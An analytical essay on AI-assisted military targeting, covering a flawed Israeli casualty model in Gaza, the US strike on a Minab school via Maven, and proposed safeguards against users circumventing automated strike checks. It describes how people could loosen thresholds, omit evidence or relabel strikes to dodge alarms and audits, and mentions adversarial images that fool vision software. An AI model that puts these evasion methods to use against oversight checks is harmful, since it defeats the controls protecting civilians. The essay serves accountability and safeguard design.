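Crowded houses like the one in Malaka could easily be typical of those a force hits when it attacks people at home. Suppose a sector has 100 houses with 16 residents each. If 80 per cent leave, 320 people remain, and the model assigns 3.2 to every house. But if 312 of them have gathered in six houses, 52 in each, and the other eight live alone, the model's total for the sector is exactly right while its estimate is too high for 94 of the 100 houses. An officer who inspected a few houses at random would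 probably think the model too cautious.

But a man chosen at random from the 320 has a 97.5 per cent chance of being in one of the six crowded houses. Strikes on people at home would therefore nearly always hit the houses where the model is most wrong. Three Israeli officers told the Times that the model did not account for people's tendency to cluster in wartime.

### The warnings about the model

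From November 2023, senior officers in the US Joint Special Operations Command repeatedly warned their Israeli counterparts that the model's estimates were disastrously inaccurate, according to two senior US military officials. In November and December, Israeli air force analysts urged colleagues to use drones more to look for civilians, but internal military assessments found that this had little or no effect for at least several weeks. The air force also did not always recheck its estimates of who was present, as it should have.

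The military could have tested the model by comparing its predictions with the number of people who died. Eleven officers involved in choosing targets said that reviewers rarely tried to count dead civilians after strikes, which made such a test almost impossible. In its statement to the newspaper, the military did not answer questions about the model, but said that its methods in general followed the law.

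Officers reportedly used the model because it was fast. Nobody has reported that they turned to it because observation had produced a figure above the limit, so the evidence points to haste more than circumvention. Haste is a weaker excuse for later strikes. An officer who used the model in October may have believed it was roughly right, but by December the military's own analysts and its closest ally had warned the military that it needed better information. Continuing to use a doubtful estimate for lack of time is reckless if the danger is clear, and it would become circumvention if officers avoided the drone search because they expected it to find too many people.

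### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit a girls' elementary school in Minab, in the south of the country. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) puts the toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children. An early report in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) put it at 175 or more.

Amnesty International's *New investigation demands accountability for deadly US strike on school* concluded that guided weapons directly hit the school and 12 structures in an adjacent compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, so the missiles do not seem to have gone astray. More likely, US forces aimed at the school because their records still described it as part of the base.

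The school building had once been part of the base. Torpey (2026), in *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike*, relays a Bloomberg investigation based on accounts from officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased review. The walls and entrances separating the school from the base appear to have been complete by 2017. A satellite image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. The school also had its own website and appeared on Google Maps.

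An analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, that tool had no link to the official target database, so the note never reached commanders. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated the database. According to a New York Times report quoted by FlowingData, the US investigation's preliminary finding is that officers at Central Command created the coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency.

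The strike reportedly used seven-year-old imagery, which would date from about 2019, after the football pitch and playground markings had appeared. Unless that imagery was much less clear than the commercial image from 2018, it may have contained evidence that the building was a school. In that case, the fault was a stale label that nobody had checked against the picture.

O'Connor lists ignored warnings among the causes given in press reports. The people who prepared the strike apparently never received the 2019 note, so "ignored" does not describe what they did very well. It would describe anyone who read the note and did nothing, or who knew that such notes were not reaching the target database.

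### What the software did

In March, Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* attributed the mistake to people. Former military leaders said the compound would have been a deliberate target, probably from a list that the United States had built over decades and that military lawyers scrutinised. People would have reviewed the targets again in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike. Military experts said the site would have come off the list if anyone had identified it as a school.

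Software plays a larger part in the later account. Officials told Bloomberg that staff had entered the Minab site into Maven with other candidates, and that Maven had recommended it as a target for the first day. Work on the target list took minutes instead of hours. Some users expected Maven to flag old records or contradictions in the intelligence, though it is unclear why.

Palantir, which built Maven, replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is primarily responsible for the quality of the data. After the strike, Palantir added features that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies, and these have reportedly caught some anomalies.

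The two accounts are compatible. People had left a false record in the database, and the software seems to have carried it into a strike list faster than the old process would have. Palantir's reply may be correct about its contract, but it does not explain how users came to rely on a test the software was not doing. Larry Lewis, the former Pentagon adviser who studied civilian casualties in Syria, told Newsweek that such deaths often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged. He warned that AI could speed up this kind of error if it simply copied existing military tasks. He also said militaries rarely ask for AI features that prevent civilian harm, and so do not get them.

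Human approval would not necessarily have helped. Witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that it may not be enough to keep control of AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). If a reviewer sees the same false record as the software, the reviewer's approval adds no independent evidence.

No public account describes Maven as able to veto a strike, so the stale record's effect on an automated check is an inference. The record could have defeated every test at once. The check would have received the label "military facility" with high certainty. It would have applied no prohibition because its map showed no school, and its damage estimate would have assumed soldiers where there were children. Google Maps could have exposed the discrepancy, but only if someone had connected the check to a source outside the military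 database.

Haste explains only part of this. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and Bloomberg's sources said that this pace left less time for further confirmation. But 50 people could spend half an hour checking each of 1,000 targets in ten hours. The school had been separate from the base for about nine years, and the United States helped to choose the day the war began. The Pentagon's civilian harm teams had fewer than 20 people left in total, which made a late correction less likely, and none of them reviewed the site before the launch.

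### The investigations and the question of intent

The Pentagon had still not released its findings on the Iran school strike by late November 2026. In July, three sources told CNN that the investigation had sat with a military command for months while leaders held off on ordering a standard review of the intelligence (*US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, 2026). Lawmakers demanded the findings that same month (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026). By September, officials said the full report had been nearly complete for months. More than 120 House Democrats had asked in March what part Maven and other AI tools played in the strike, and the Pentagon had not answered publicly, citing the investigation.

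Reuters' *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (2026) reports the conclusions that a United Nations fact-finding mission published in September. The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that US forces had carried out the attack, and concluded that it was indiscriminate and a war crime. It found no evidence of military use of the school. It considered the failure to update the intelligence and confirm the target reckless rather than negligent, because the United States knew of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian object.

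"Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal court requires for a conviction, and the US government has not publicly accepted responsibility. The mission also found that US forces had relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. Press accounts of an old entry on a target list do not include this detail. Both could be true, in which case the commander's reported presence was a second input that needed checking.

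Recklessness differs from circumvention, because a reckless planner accepts a known risk that the information is wrong but does not choose or alter it to get the strike approved. The public evidence on Minab gives no sign that anyone tried to reverse a refusal, altered a record, or hid the 2019 note from the planners. On that evidence, the failure was somewhere between neglect and recklessness, depending on how much the responsible officers knew about the state of their records.

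President Trump said in June that nobody had intentionally attacked a girls' school. Even if that is true, someone may have circumvented the safeguards, because a planner can sincerely believe a site is a base and still leave out a report that casts doubt on it. The Minab strike would look like circumvention if, for example, a planner had seen the 2019 note and left it out of the file to keep the site on the target list, or if commanders had skipped a final check because earlier checks kept removing targets. Skipping that check only to keep up the pace would be recklessness rather than circumvention. The intelligence review that leaders had reportedly delayed could help distinguish these possibilities if it traced who saw the note, who reviewed the building, and why nobody changed the record.

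## Safeguards against changed definitions, limits and inputs

No armed force has publicly described how it would protect a strike check from its own users. The possible safeguards come from human targeting procedures, engineers' proposals and ordinary auditing, so how well they would protect an automated veto can only be inferred.

### Two approvals for every loosened setting

In the published design, the ethical governor's two-key rule protects its permanent prohibitions but not its thresholds, target values or maps. Extending the rule to every setting would stop one person from adjusting a number alone after a refusal, which is the simplest kind of circumvention. One of Abraham's sources added about 1,200 people to an alert system on his own initiative. If the change had required a second signature, he would at least have had to explain it to someone.

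The second person who approves a change must be free to refuse it. A colleague from the same Israeli unit would probably have approved a change while superiors were shouting for more targets. A lawyer or analyst who reports to a different commander, and gains nothing from a high number of strikes, would be a better choice. Generals Ramms and McKiernan in effect acted as second approvers in 2009, when they refused to apply the NATO text that made Afghan drug traffickers targets. A captain reviewing thresholds on a night shift would find it much harder to refuse than a general would.

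A waiting period would also help. Loosened settings could take effect after 24 hours and then apply to every target, while tightened ones apply at once. A commander whose strike is blocked would then gain little by loosening a setting, since the target may be gone by the next day. If the strike cannot wait, the commander can still override the check, which is quicker and leaves a clear record.

Both people should also see what a change would do before they sign. The software could rerun last month's requests under the proposed setting. If a lower threshold would have reversed 3 of 50 refusals, the change is modest, but if it would have reversed 45, it nearly disables the test. The rerun would understate the effect, because a lower threshold also leads people to request strikes they would not have proposed before.

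None of these safeguards restrains a high command that controls both keys. Israel's military leadership ordered the higher limit on civilian deaths in October 2023, and any two officers under its command would presumably have entered the new number. A check could have recorded the order but not prevented it. Only a body outside the chain of command, such as a court or a parliamentary committee, could hold a key that the leadership did not control, and a government at war is unlikely to grant it one.

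### A record that exposes later tampering

For every request, including refused ones, the software could save the definitions, thresholds, limits and map version in force, the source and age of each input, and the label on the strike. Engineers can make such a record tamper-evident with a hash, a short code that a program computes from some data and that changes if anyone alters the data. If $r_k$ is the record of request number $k$ and $H$ is the hash function, the stored code is

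$$h_k = H(h_{k-1}, r_k).$$

Each code depends on the one before, so altering record 500 changes every code from 500 onwards. Someone with full control of the computer could recalculate them all. To guard against that, a body outside the command would need to receive the latest code regularly, perhaps every hour. It could hold the codes without seeing the secret records.

An auditor with access to the records could then find a refusal at 14:02, a lower threshold at 14:09 and an approval at 14:11. If the software also saved every answer from analysts, the auditor could see that an operator had left out two negative reports and sent only the third, which was positive. A field for AI involvement would let US Central Command say whether software had helped to select a target, which it could not do after the strike that killed Abdul-Rahman.

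The hash preserves an entry whether or not it is true. Talon Anvil reportedly logged distant attacks as self-defence, and a tamper-proof record would have kept that label. Air Force lawyers compared the cell's claims with video, but this apparently did not end the practice. The record is useful only if someone with the power to act reads it.

It is also better for software to write the record than for users to fill it in. Offices reported their own progress on the Pentagon's civilian harm plan in a tracking tool, and an official told the Department of Defense Inspector General that the data were incomplete and inaccurate. The Joint Staff replied that it had verified what commands reported, but the inspectors could not confirm this from the tool.

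### Counting unidentified people as civilians

Under the Pentagon's manual, civilian status is now the default when choosing targets. If an automated check also applied that default when estimating deaths, it would block both the rule that counts military-age males as fighters and the assumption that everyone left in a zone is a fighter.

If nobody has looked inside a house, the check should not record zero civilians or rely on a district average. For the Malaka house in Gaza City, it could have counted all 16 pre-war residents as being at home. That estimate would have exceeded a limit of five civilian deaths but not the limit of 20, and the surviving brothers counted 52 people.

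Operators could get around the default by counting people as identified on weak evidence. If the share of men with a confirmed identity rises from 10 to 60 per cent in a month without any extra surveillance, the default is probably no longer working. The default also doesn't guard against confident but wrong labels, such as one Lavender might give an ambulance driver.

### Evidence the requesting unit does not control

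A second source helps only if it can be right when the first is wrong. Suppose each of two sources misses the civilians at a site 20 per cent of the time. Both will miss them 4 per cent of the time if their errors are independent, but 20 per cent of the time if both copy the same database. At Minab, staff reviewed the building several times without correcting the outdated record. A new satellite image, examined by an analyst who had not seen the old label, would have been a better test than another review of the file.

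Independent evidence would also have made Talon Anvil's reported methods harder to use. The software could send each video to analysts chosen at random from a pool the cell did not manage, and collect all their answers. It could take the drone feed directly and block approval if the camera turned away. At Baghuz, a second drone with a sharper camera was already overhead, so a check connected to both feeds would have included evidence the cell lacked.

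Involving people outside the unit need not take long. Waldman and Paradis note that when 40 American special operators were under attack at Deir al-Zour, the orders for air strikes appear to have gone through the air operations centre in Qatar. The strikes at Baghuz and the Tabqa Dam, by contrast, surprised that centre's staff. Deir al-Zour shows that troops in serious danger can use the normal channel, though a sudden ambush might allow less time than that overnight battle did.

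US forces have tried using people to provide independent evidence. Central Command added red team analysts and specialists in the civilian environment to its targeting process for Operation Poseidon Archer, a campaign against the Houthis in Yemen, according to the Department of War's *Annual Report on the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence* (2026). Red teams deliberately look for faults in a plan, including misidentified targets. The department does not say how many strikes these analysts and specialists stopped or changed.

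The same centre built a map layer of civilian life for Maven. In an exercise, its AI assistant cut the time staff needed to validate information about the civilian environment by 97 per cent. If that speed holds up in combat, lack of time becomes a weaker excuse for skipping validation. But the figure doesn't measure accuracy, and an assistant that relied on the old Minab record would have validated the same record faster.

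### Weapons that recognise protected signs

*Artificial Intelligence in Weapons* (Galliott and Scholz, 2018) proposes putting a small check inside the weapon. A missile's sensors would look for signs of surrender, protected sites, and protected symbols such as the red cross. If any of these appeared unexpectedly in the target area, the missile would abort the attack despite its orders.

They call this "minimally-just" AI and contrast it with the ethical governor, which they describe as the most advanced attempt at a "maximally-just" system. The governor has to reason about everything that is permissible, including proportionality, which they consider prone to error. Their weapon would need only a short list of things it must not attack. Engineers would write that list into its program, so an operator could not adjust the list for a mission.

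This would close some gaps left by a check at headquarters. If someone deleted a hospital from the map, a missile could still recognise the red cross on the hospital's roof. It might also stop an attack on people who raised a white flag after approval. Because the device can only call off attacks, a missed symbol leaves people no worse off than an ordinary missile would, unless relying on the device has made planners careless.

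The main weakness is the word "unexpectedly". Target data still come from outside the weapon, and Galliott and Scholz leave decisions about already known protected objects to the targeting process. Planners could therefore prevent the abort by recording a hospital as a known military objective. The Tabqa Dam strike could have passed the check in the same way, even if the dam had carried the three orange circles used to mark protected dams, because the task force knew it was bombing a dam.

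Most of the civilians in the reported cases had no symbol that a weapon could recognise. The Malaka family's house was an ordinary home, and the crowd at Baghuz carried no emblem. Galliott and Scholz suggest programming the locations of schools into weapons, but at Minab those locations might have come from the same outdated records.

Galliott and Scholz also consider deception. Fighters could paint a red cross on an arms store to protect it, which is a war crime if they use that protection to kill or injure an enemy. The researchers answer that a force could check the site against the Red Cross's own information. Someone could also disguise a real emblem so that a camera fails to read it. In a 2017 experiment, researchers altered stop signs so that software read every one as a speed limit sign. A second team tested software that first had to find the sign in a scene, and that software identified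 the altered signs correctly every time. Galliott and Scholz conclude that a universal disguise would be difficult outside the laboratory, but they call for more research. They would publish the code and training images so that others could find weaknesses, though attackers could also use them to practise.

### Alarms for sudden changes

An increase in self-defence claims is one of the easiest signs to detect. Suppose such claims normally account for a share $p_0$ of strikes, and a unit carries out $n$ strikes in a month. A standard alarm goes off when the share exceeds

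$$p_0 + 3\sqrt{\frac{p_0(1-p_0)}{n}}.$$

With a normal share of 20 per cent, the alarm goes off above 32 per cent for 100 strikes and above about 58 per cent for ten. The 80 per cent share that an Air Force officer attributed to Talon Anvil in late 2018 would have exceeded both limits.

The normal share of self-defence claims has to stay fixed. If staff recalculated it from the previous month, a unit could raise its own share by two percentage points a month, from 20 to 80 per cent in two and a half years, without setting off the alarm.

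An alarm shows only that something has changed. A real enemy offensive would also produce more self-defence strikes, so a reviewer would have to compare the self-defence claims with independent reports of attacks on friendly troops. Stopping all self-defence strikes when the alarm goes off could get soldiers killed.

Operators who know about the alarm may switch to a different label, such as "dynamic". They would find it harder to hide a cluster of estimates just inside the limit. Suppose the limit is five civilian deaths, and in a normal month about 20 strikes have an estimate of five and another 20 have an estimate of six. If the figures become 37 and three, staff may be lowering estimates to get approval, or they may be choosing smaller bombs, as a limit should encourage them to do. The saved inputs would show which of these had happened.

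A jump in the approval rate would have revealed Israel's new limit within hours, but the alarm would have gone to the command that had just ordered the change. An alarm about a leadership decision therefore has to reach someone outside that leadership.

### Comparing forecasts with deaths

The other safeguards concern what people enter before a strike, and counting the dead afterwards tests all those entries together. If a check forecast 60 civilian deaths across 50 strikes and investigators find 150, something in the definitions, estimates or labels is wrong, even if every entry looked reasonable.

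The investigators need to choose strikes at random. If they look only at strikes that drew complaints, they will overstate the error rate, and if they visit only places that are easy to reach, they may miss the worst errors. In a large war, sampling would also be more practical than investigating every strike. A study that the civilian protection centre commissioned from the Institute for Defense Analyses concluded that such wars might require broad assessments instead of the usual investigation of each incident.

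American strike assessments have some independence, because the Department of War says that assessors must not have been directly involved in the strike. But the commander, or someone the commander appoints, decides whether to approve the assessment and can return it with further guidance. The assessors also use the military's own definition of a civilian.

Official and independent counts can differ widely. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* estimates that American actions there have killed between 91 and 167 civilians since 2007, while US forces have confirmed five. A forecast tested against the official count could look accurate while missing most of the deaths in the independent one. Airwars relies heavily on local reports, so its range could be wrong in either direction.

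The gap may become harder to examine. *US Announces Two More Airstrikes in Somalia* (2026) reports that US Africa Command had acknowledged 106 strikes in Somalia by 3 December 2026, but that in 2025 it stopped publishing casualty estimates and assessments of possible civilian harm.

Waldman and Paradis propose an automatic, independent audit after any strike that skips the normal process. The more steps a unit had skipped, the more thorough the audit would be. Operators in real danger could still act immediately, but those who claimed self-defence for convenience would know that auditors would examine that claim. They cite a ruling by Israel's Supreme Court that required an independent investigation after certain targeted killings.

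That precedent also shows that a requirement may achieve little in practice, since reviewers in the Gaza war reportedly made few attempts to count the dead. The ruling concerned targeted killings and may not apply to every strike in a full-scale war, but a force that can order 1,000 strikes could also pay people to investigate a sample of them.

An inspector general is somewhat more independent of commanders. In May 2026 the Department of War Inspector General (2026) opened an evaluation of how US Southern Command, which carries out the boat strikes, follows its targeting process. If the inspectors check only whether staff followed that process, they will not review the decision to call everyone on the boats a combatant.

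### What strict safeguards cost

The most obvious drawback of safeguards is delay, which can lead users to avoid them. Talon Anvil's operators may have abused the self-defence label, but they had a reason to look for a shortcut because the ordinary process was slow.

A strict check that users avoid may protect fewer people than a more lenient one. Suppose 20 of 100 proposed strikes would be unlawful. A strict check catches 18 of them but wrongly refuses 30 of the 80 lawful strikes. Frustrated users then send half of all their proposals through a process without the check, so it catches only nine. A more lenient check that catches 14 and wrongly refuses five would prevent more unlawful strikes if users kept sending all their proposals through it.

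Engineers could make avoidance harder by connecting the check to the weapon's release, but a force could still choose a different weapon. The better remedy is to reduce wrongful refusals and publish how many strikes bypass the check alongside how many pass it.

Safeguards can also block justified changes. In the invented case of the rocket team, earlier tests supported a lower threshold, but a 24-hour wait before lowering it could have let the team fire again. An override would solve that problem, provided commanders do not treat every override as a failure. If officers lose promotions for overriding the check, they will have another reason to change its settings.

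### The American civilian harm programme

The United States began building several of these safeguards for human decisions in 2022. The Pentagon's plan listed 133 actions, including red teams, a shared database of civilian harm and standard methods of assessment. The inspector general found that by February 2025 the department had mostly completed seven of the plan's 11 objectives and partly completed the other four.

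The programme had problems before the Trump administration cut it. Many offices struggled to hire qualified people, and the steering committee did not settle which offices were responsible for each action until December 2024. The inspectors also found that commands needed common standards for positive identification, the procedure for confirming that a target is what it seems to be. Without them, it is hard to tell when a command has lowered its own standard.

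In early 2025, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth asked senior commanders whether to keep the programme with 65 per cent fewer staff, reduce it to a small office in Washington, or abolish it. The Advocate reports that nine chose to keep it with fewer staff and none chose to abolish it. That March, Ismay and Khan reported in *Hegseth cuts Pentagon work on preventing civilian harm* that officials had told staff their offices would close.

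The civilian protection centre shrank from about 40 people in January 2025 to nine by the end of September. The Army stopped paying for red team instructors and for the database, which had been on course to open on 1 October. In May 2025 the Pentagon asked Congress to repeal the law that requires the centre to exist. As of April 2026, Hegseth had not announced a formal decision on the programme.

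The inspector general warned that the department might no longer comply with its own civilian harm policy, which federal law also requires. The inspector general recommended a plan to ensure compliance, but the under secretary for policy did not agree that one was needed. Army Times (2026) reports that a lawmaker told the Pentagon at a House hearing that it was already breaking the law. According to The Intercept (2026), the centre's former chief of harm assessments called the inspector general's report a "whitewash" that played down the damage.

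On the day of the report's release, the top US commander in the war with Iran said the United States had no means of corroborating reports of strikes on hospitals and schools. The abandoned database could have helped with that. The department cut most of the centre's staff even though the law required the centre to exist. So an independent auditor for a strike check would need a budget and appointments that the armed forces could not control.

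### Somalia before and after Maven

*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), which Airwars published in November, examined civilian harm in Somalia after Maven arrived there. It compared alleged US strikes in the two years before December 2017 with those in the two years after. At that stage, Maven's software helped analysts find people and vehicles in drone video, but it could not veto a strike.

Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) relays the figures below. The deaths per strike are calculated from the first two rows.

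| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Civilians killed per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes reported to have killed or injured civilians | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase in civilian deaths came from the higher number of strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The additional strikes therefore account for 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher number killed per strike accounts for the other 19.

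The share of strikes that harmed civilians also rose, but the numbers are small. If the true counts were 9 of 64 strikes before and 32 of 153 after, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about a quarter of the time if the underlying risk had not changed. This calculation assumes the strikes were independent, which they may not have been.

Any of three other changes at around the same time could have increased both the number of strikes and the risk of each one. In March 2017, President Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia as areas of active hostilities, which removed the requirement for near certainty that a strike would harm no civilians. The looser rules would therefore have applied for about nine months of the earlier period and all of the later one. The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military made more use of private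 contractors.

The data also have limits. Airwars combines news reports, military statements, social media and other sources. *Appendix A* (2023), which draws on its records, counts 329 likely US air strikes on al-Shabaab or al-Qaeda in Somalia, of which Africa Command had claimed 245. Other forces may have carried out some of the remaining 84, and reporting may have been more complete in one period than the other.

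Shabibi cites early Maven models that detected less than 30 per cent of objects in unfamiliar terrain, and at times less than 10 per cent. These rates may not apply to Somalia, because engineers first trained the models on thousands of hours of drone video from there. A low detection rate also does not necessarily mean more civilian deaths, because missing a vehicle could lead either to no attack or to an attack carried out without considering the people inside.

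The study weakens the claim that AI made strikes safer, because deaths per strike rose, but it does not show that Maven caused the increase. Shabibi acknowledges that other factors contributed. Palantir, which later took over much of Maven, says its technology is critical to protecting civilians. A fairer test would compare strikes with and without Maven under the same rules and in the same months, but the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI. A record of the software used in each strike would make that comparison possible.

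### Proposals in Congress and from the Red Cross

Members of Congress have concentrated on keeping people involved in military decisions. The defence bill approved by the Senate Armed Services Committee in June 2026 emphasises human judgment and responsibility, while urging the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of AI and autonomous weapons, according to Liang (2026) in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The House committee's version would go further by extending the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons to mission planning and target selection, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*.

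The House proposal could bring systems like Maven under the directive. But a person who approves each strike may still be relying on a lowered threshold or an old map, so a requirement for human judgment would also need controls on settings and data. The Institute for Law & AI notes that Congress has already required a standard framework for assessing the Pentagon's AI models. But an assessment before deployment would not reveal that someone had changed the limit on civilian deaths a month later.

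In June 2026 President Trump issued a memorandum with an update to the autonomous weapons directive. It called for "rigorous oversight" but did not specify who would provide it, Small Wars Journal (2026) reports.

Since 2021, the ICRC has asked governments for a treaty banning autonomous weapons that are designed to attack people or whose effects users cannot predict. For other autonomous weapons, it wants limits on the types of target and on the duration, area and scale of use. A single military command would find it harder to loosen treaty limits than limits in a software menu, though a state would still have to apply them honestly.

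Governments met at the United Nations in November 2026 to decide whether to start negotiating such a treaty. Bot Mutiny reports that the definition under discussion covers systems that both select and strike a target, so it would leave out systems that recommend targets, such as Maven.
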